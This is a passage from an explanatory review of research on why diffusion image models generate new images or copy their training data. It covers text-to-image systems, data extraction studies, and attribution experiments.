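The two accounts are compatible if patch matching describes an early stage of learning. Kamb and Ganguli report in a talk abstract, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, that the local theory's images correlate strongly with those of more powerful models early in training. Favero and colleagues would expect this, because local rules take the fewest examples to learn. With further training, the network would learn which parts belong together, and attention lets it apply this knowledge directly across the picture.

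The patch formulas predict a particular image from its starting noise, which the hierarchical account can't do. The hierarchical account explains why a new image can be coherent as a whole, but not why a large network avoids copying. The U-Nets that learned the artificial rules were large enough to memorize their training sets, and the researchers avoided this by stopping training early.

The accounts also differ on what causes mistakes such as a third sleeve. In the patch formulas, these mistakes occur because the patches are small late in sampling, so more training images would not remove them unless the patches also grew. In the hierarchical account, they occur because the network hasn't yet learned a high-level rule, so more data should help.

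To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train networks with and without attention on increasing numbers of clothing pictures and count the extra sleeves in the images generated before copying begins. If extra sleeves became rarer only in the networks with attention, the limit would be how far information can travel across the image. If they became rarer in both, a shortage of data would be the better explanation.

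## How much of this holds for large text-to-image models?

Most of the networks in these experiments generate small pictures from noise alone, or from noise and a class label. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt, and they train on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web. Some of the explanations apply to these systems with little change, but prompts and duplicated training pictures make copying easier than it is in the simpler experiments.

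### What a deployed system adds

Stable Diffusion removes noise from compressed versions of pictures, called latents, rather than from pixels. An encoder compresses each picture of 512 × 512 pixels into a latent of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, which has 48 times fewer values. The diffusion model generates a latent, and a decoder turns it into a picture. Another network converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which attention layers make available at every position in the latent.

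Most systems also use guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. If D(y; c) is the denoiser's output with prompt c and D(y) is its output without a prompt, the sampler uses

D(y; c) + w (D(y; c) − D(y))

The weight w is zero without guidance. With guidance, the combined function is generally not the best denoiser for any distribution of images, so the earlier argument about where the exact flow ends no longer applies.

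| Feature | Assumption it breaks | Tests of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | the denoiser works on pixels | fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, sensitivity maps in a later version |
| Text prompts | the noisy image is the only clue to the training image | small models with detailed conditions, word removal in a later Stable Diffusion |
| Guidance | the sampler follows the score of one distribution | denoising errors in ImageNet models |
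| Transformers | the architecture imposes locality and equivariance | masking and removal of attention in ImageNet models |
| Web-scale data | copying starts after a known number of steps per image | mostly extrapolation from small datasets |
| Duplicates | every training image counts once | searches for copies in Stable Diffusion and Imagen |

Using latents changes the explanation least. The derivation of the empirical optimal denoiser works for any array of numbers, so sampling with the exact solution ends at an encoded training picture, which the decoder turns into a near-copy. The training-time account also holds for latents, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* showed by fine-tuning the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1 while keeping the text encoder, image encoder and decoder fixed. By the end of fine-tuning, the outputs' average similarity to their nearest training pictures had doubled,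 and some outputs were recognisable copies.

The patch formulas are harder to test at this scale. The latents of 160 million pictures contain about 2.6 trillion numbers, or 10 terabytes, and computing an exact formula would require comparing them with the noisy image at every sampling step. Text prompts add a more basic problem, because Kamb and Ganguli's formula for a requested class averages over the training images of that class, but a caption may belong to only one picture.

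### A prompt that belongs to one picture

With prompts, the exact solution averages only the training images that have the requested prompt:

D(y; σ, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, summed over the images with cᵢ = c

If only one training image has a given prompt, the sum over images with that prompt has one term, so the denoiser returns that image whatever the noisy input. Identifying one of 160 million images takes ln(160,000,000), or 18.9 nats of information, and a unique caption supplies all of it. An ImageNet class label supplies only 6.9 of the 14.1 nats needed to identify one of 1.28 million images, which leaves about 1,300 candidates.

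Kim and Lee point out that training adds noise to the images but not to the prompts. The loss therefore determines the denoiser's output for every noisy image, but only when the prompt is a training caption. A text-to-image model could fit its training data perfectly, copy a training image whenever it received that image's caption, and still generate something new for a new prompt. In this respect, a text-to-image model is closer to supervised learning than a model without prompts is.

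Kim and Lee's result that a more informative condition lets a smaller network copy comes from a random-features network trained on Gaussian data. Suppose each direction in image space has variance 1, and the condition leaves a variance of v unexplained. For wide networks and large training sets, the training error is approximately

ρv / (ρv + σ²)

averaged over directions, on a scale where 1 means that the network has learned nothing about the noise. The number ρ is close to 1 for a relatively narrow network, which learns the true denoiser, and falls towards 0 as the network becomes wide enough to fit each training image. At σ² = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the error is 0.83 if the condition explains nothing and 0.33 if it explains 90% of the variance. Without the condition, the network would need a ρ of 0.01 to reach the same error.

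A sufficiently detailed condition almost determines the picture, so even the true denoiser would nearly reproduce it. This part of the effect has little to do with storing images. Kim and Lee count any output that matches a training image as copying, so they include these cases. In one version of their model, where the condition reveals some directions exactly and nothing about the others, the ratio of the training error to the true denoiser's error doesn't depend on how many directions the condition reveals.

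Their U-Nets, trained on 32,768 small faces, copied mainly when given conditions from the training set. With new conditions, fewer than 0.2% of the outputs were copies in all settings but one. In that setting, the condition was a 2 × 2 version of the face, so a new condition could easily resemble a training one. The networks received all these conditions as images, through an extra input channel. Text-to-image models take in text through attention, which could change how easily they link a prompt to a picture.

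### Local rules for prompts

The patch formulas don't explain how a model combines familiar things in a new way, such as a cat eating sushi. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to prompts. It defines a score as local and conditional if its value at each pixel depends on only some of the other pixels and only some parts of the prompt.

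This holds exactly if the image divides into separate regions, each controlled by one part of the prompt:

p(x | c₁, …, c_K) = p · p(region 1 | c₁) ⋯ p(region K | c_K)

Noise is independent at each pixel, so the noisy distribution factors in the same way. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient at a pixel in region 1 comes only from the term for region 1. A model that has learned each term could therefore handle combinations it has never seen. Bradley also proves the converse, that if the score splits by region in this way, the distribution factors by region.

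To test the idea, she trained U-Nets on computer-generated scenes containing one to three simple objects, then asked them to generate scenes with more objects at chosen locations. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could place correctly at least some of the time.

| Location information in training | Standard U-Net | U-Net with enforced locality |
|---|---|---|
| all objects, marked on a grid | 7 | not tested |
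| one random object, marked on a grid | 2 | 9 |
| all objects, given as a list | 3 | 9 |

In the successful standard model, pixels depended on the locations of nearby objects at high noise. The other two lacked this property, and building it into the network fixed them without new training data. Locality is therefore a cause of the new combinations in this setting. The two grid models also relied on nearby pixels even at high noise, unlike networks trained on CIFAR-10. Bradley attributes this to the scenes containing several nearly independent objects. That explanation supports the view that image statistics shape locality.

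She then examined SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Pixels depended mainly on their neighbours, especially at low noise. But removing a word from the prompt had almost the same effect at different positions, so the word "dog" didn't act mainly on the left. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places.

A style such as watercolour affects every pixel, so Bradley also looked for separation in the network's internal features. She used 24 concepts in four categories: animals, art styles, foods and accessories. She measured how each concept changed the features, then compared the directions of these changes. Concepts from the same category had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, and those from different categories 0.27 to 0.33, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.6. The ratio was 1.42 for pixels and 1.31 for latents, so the features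 separated categories only slightly better than the pixels did. Her theory predicts a similarity of zero for concepts that combine independently, though a similarity of zero would not prove that they do.

Bradley calls the SDXL results suggestive. SDXL's training data are also undisclosed, so no one can check which combinations are new to it. So she repeated the feature test on a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs and got similar results. That model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was not in its training set.

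### Copies in Stable Diffusion and Imagen

*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) was among the first studies to search a large text-to-image model's output for copies of training images. It counted a copied object as replication even if the rest of the picture was new. To catch such cases, one of its methods divided each image's features into chunks and scored a pair of images by their best-matching chunk.

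Somepalli and colleagues found that models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces copied whole pictures, while one trained on the full collection generated faces that were similar to training images but not the same. They found no copying in a model trained on ImageNet. But Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on far more images, clearly copied some of them and assembled other pictures from copied foregrounds and backgrounds. The researchers expected their search to underestimate the copying, because it covered only 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images.

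Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted copies of whole pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they compared the result with the training data. The test relies on the exact solution's prediction that a unique prompt produces the same picture from any starting noise. They also tested Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million.

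| Captions tested | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Most-duplicated images | 107 copied of 350,000 | 23 copied of 1,000 |
| Images least like the rest of the training set | 0 copied of 10,000 | 3 copied of 500 |

Of the 107 copies, 94 met a strict limit on pixel distance, and Carlini and colleagues found the other 13 by eye. The first row doesn't show that Imagen copies more often, because its 1,000 captions were the most extreme cases, while Stable Diffusion's 350,000 included many less-duplicated images. The second row is a fairer comparison, and Imagen copied more there too. The three images it copied there had no duplicates, so duplication isn't necessary for copying.

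None of these figures measures how often ordinary users get copies. Carlini and colleagues chose captions likely to produce copies, which raises the count. But they would have missed any caption that produced a copy in fewer than 10 of 500 attempts.

Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This fits the training-time account, because in a training set of N images, appearing k times instead of once raises a picture's influence on the loss from about 1/N to about k/N. Carlini and colleagues give the training set's size as 160 million images, so by this estimate a picture that appears 100 times is as easy to learn as one that appears once among 1.6 million. They acknowledge that the link between duplication and recovery looks stronger than it is because they chose captions by how often the images were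 duplicated.

A follow-up by Somepalli's group found that text conditioning was about as important to copying as duplication was, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). Copying was common in models with text prompts but much less frequent in those without.

### Newer models and partial copies

Removing duplicates from the training data seems to have made exact copies rarer. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests ways to suppress copying in two versions of Stable Diffusion. It covers exact copies only in version 1.4, because they are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, and for version 2.0 it covers only template copying, in which a model reproduces a recurring layout with variations.

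*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) includes only about 25 clear copies in its test set for a copy detector, and explains that such copies are hard to get from modern models. But the newest model it tests is Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022.

Signs of copying remain in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they are subtler. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a picture template that version 1.4 reproduced in full. Version 3.5 generated a distorted picture, but the researchers could still identify the template from a person's pose. This is one example, not a measured rate, but it shows how a model can pass a test for whole-picture copies while still reproducing parts of a training picture.

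Such partial copies may be common. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) divides outputs into foreground and background before looking for matches, and finds more copying than whole-image tests do. A failed search also doesn't prove that a model has memorized nothing, because some memorized data may be impossible to extract (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

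### When training images leave a trace without copies

A model can treat its training images differently from new ones without copying them. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to test whether a given CIFAR-10 image was in a model's training set. They compared the model's denoising error on the image with the errors of other models, some of which had trained on it. This identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They found copies of only 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images among a million outputs of similar models.

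Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call such a difference structural memorization. They measured it with the relative gap

G(σ) = (validation error − training error) / training error

in strong models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR. The gap was largest at intermediate noise, and it grew with training time and model size. In long runs, the validation error eventually rose while the training error kept falling.

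They reproduced this pattern with points on a circle. To imitate an imperfect network, they calculated the best denoiser for a distribution in which each training point is a small cloud of width δ:

D_δ(y; σ) = (δ²y + σ²D(y; s)) / s², with s² = σ² + δ²

Here D is the empirical optimal denoiser. At high noise, D_δ returns roughly the average of all the points, so the training and validation errors are similar. When σ is much smaller than δ, it returns its input almost unchanged, and the errors are again similar. At noise levels in between, it pulls inputs towards training points, which lowers the training error but raises the validation error. A smaller δ widens the gap between the two errors, as longer training does in a network.

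Denoising errors are measured on noisy photographs rather than on images being generated, so Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the sampling process. At each stage of generating an ImageNet picture, they compared the features of the model's current estimate of the final image with those of the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar validation images. The estimates were closer to the training images, and this gap grew with training time and model size. A constant gap could reflect differences between the two reference sets, but a growing gap is harder to explain by those differences.

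The estimates did not become less similar to the validation images, so the models were becoming both more realistic and more biased towards their training data. Kaiser and Kollmann cite Jerome Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who found that generated samples can move unusually close to the training data while the test error is still falling. Stopping training when the test error starts to rise may therefore prevent copies without preventing this bias.

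Restricting the denoiser to small windows of the image greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that much of it comes from relations between distant parts of the image. More specific conditions widened the gap. When Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and retrained the model, the increase was mainly at higher noise, where the condition has the most influence. Moderate guidance also widened the gap, but strong guidance reduced it, apparently because it distorted the results for all images.

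Kaiser and Kollmann describe text-to-image models as an extreme case of specific conditioning. This is a reasonable extrapolation from their results and those of Kim and Lee, but all the models they tested used class labels. They also do not establish how the bias relates to copying in finished pictures.

### Removing one image, person or artist

Another way to measure how much an image depends on the training data is to remove some of the data and generate the image again. Retraining a model for every removal would take too much computation. Dai and Gifford avoid this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Nature Communications, 2026) by averaging the outputs of several networks trained on overlapping parts of the data. They first described the method in a preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

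With four networks, A to D, each of six images can be used to train a different pair (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD). To remove the AB image, the researchers switch off networks A and B. Each of the other five images is still in the training data of C or D. With 20 networks, 184,756 images could each be assigned to a different set of ten.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 such ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections. They removed one unit at a time and kept the starting noise the same. In 16 ensembles the unit was a single image, in six it was all pictures of one person, and in two it was all works by one artist. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change that any single removal caused. On average, this maximum fell as the training set grew, even though it covered more removals, which by itself would tend to increase it. It also fell when they measured changes in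 image features instead of pixels, and when the models used text prompts.

One ensemble was trained on 50,000 artworks. The training image closest to one of its outputs was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly changed the output. So the training image most similar to an output may not have influenced it. In a separate test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever training image the researchers removed.

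Dai and Gifford ran several checks that ruled out simpler explanations. The pattern held when they removed a fixed share of the data each time, and when the networks processed every image equally often. Switching off networks can change the output even if the removed image had no influence, and this disturbance would also shrink as networks trained on different data come to agree. To address this, they retrained 1,282 models on handwritten digits without using ensembles. Removing an image again had less effect with 1,024 training images than with 256, though this covers only a small part of the range of dataset sizes.

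The result fits the split-data experiment. If two networks trained on completely different faces generate nearly the same picture, removing one face from either training set should have little effect on that picture.

### Low influence is not independence

A generated picture can depend on a style or subject that appears in thousands of training images without depending much on any one of them. Similarly, an average of a million numbers depends entirely on those numbers but hardly changes when one is removed.

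If the training set contains duplicates, an output can be a copy and still be unattributable by the single-image test. Suppose a model copies a photograph that appears 100 times in its training set. Removing one copy leaves 99, and the output stays the same. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. Dai and Gifford suggest that redundancy in the data makes outputs unattributable, and that removing duplicates could make them easier to attribute.

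Removing an artist's work from a dataset helps only if the labels identify all of it. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about removing David Hockney's works. Dai said that a model might still generate something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained. These could be parodies, or photographs with the painting in the background.

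In WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford goes further and says we can think of such models as creative systems that don't simply copy. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measures how much an output changes after a removal, not how close the output is to the training data.

The results also can't be used to audit commercial systems. The method needs a specially built ensemble, so no one can apply it to a finished model such as Imagen. The largest training set had 162,770 images, while some deployed models were trained on about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. Web data also contain many more duplicates than curated collections. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that the trend describes average behaviour, and that a model trained on a vast dataset can still generate an attributable image.

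They also limit their conclusion to single images, people and artists, and do not rule out attribution to larger groups. *GUDA* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the influence of such groups, such as all the training images in one style. It briefly trains a finished model further to approximate what the model would be like if it had never been trained on the group.
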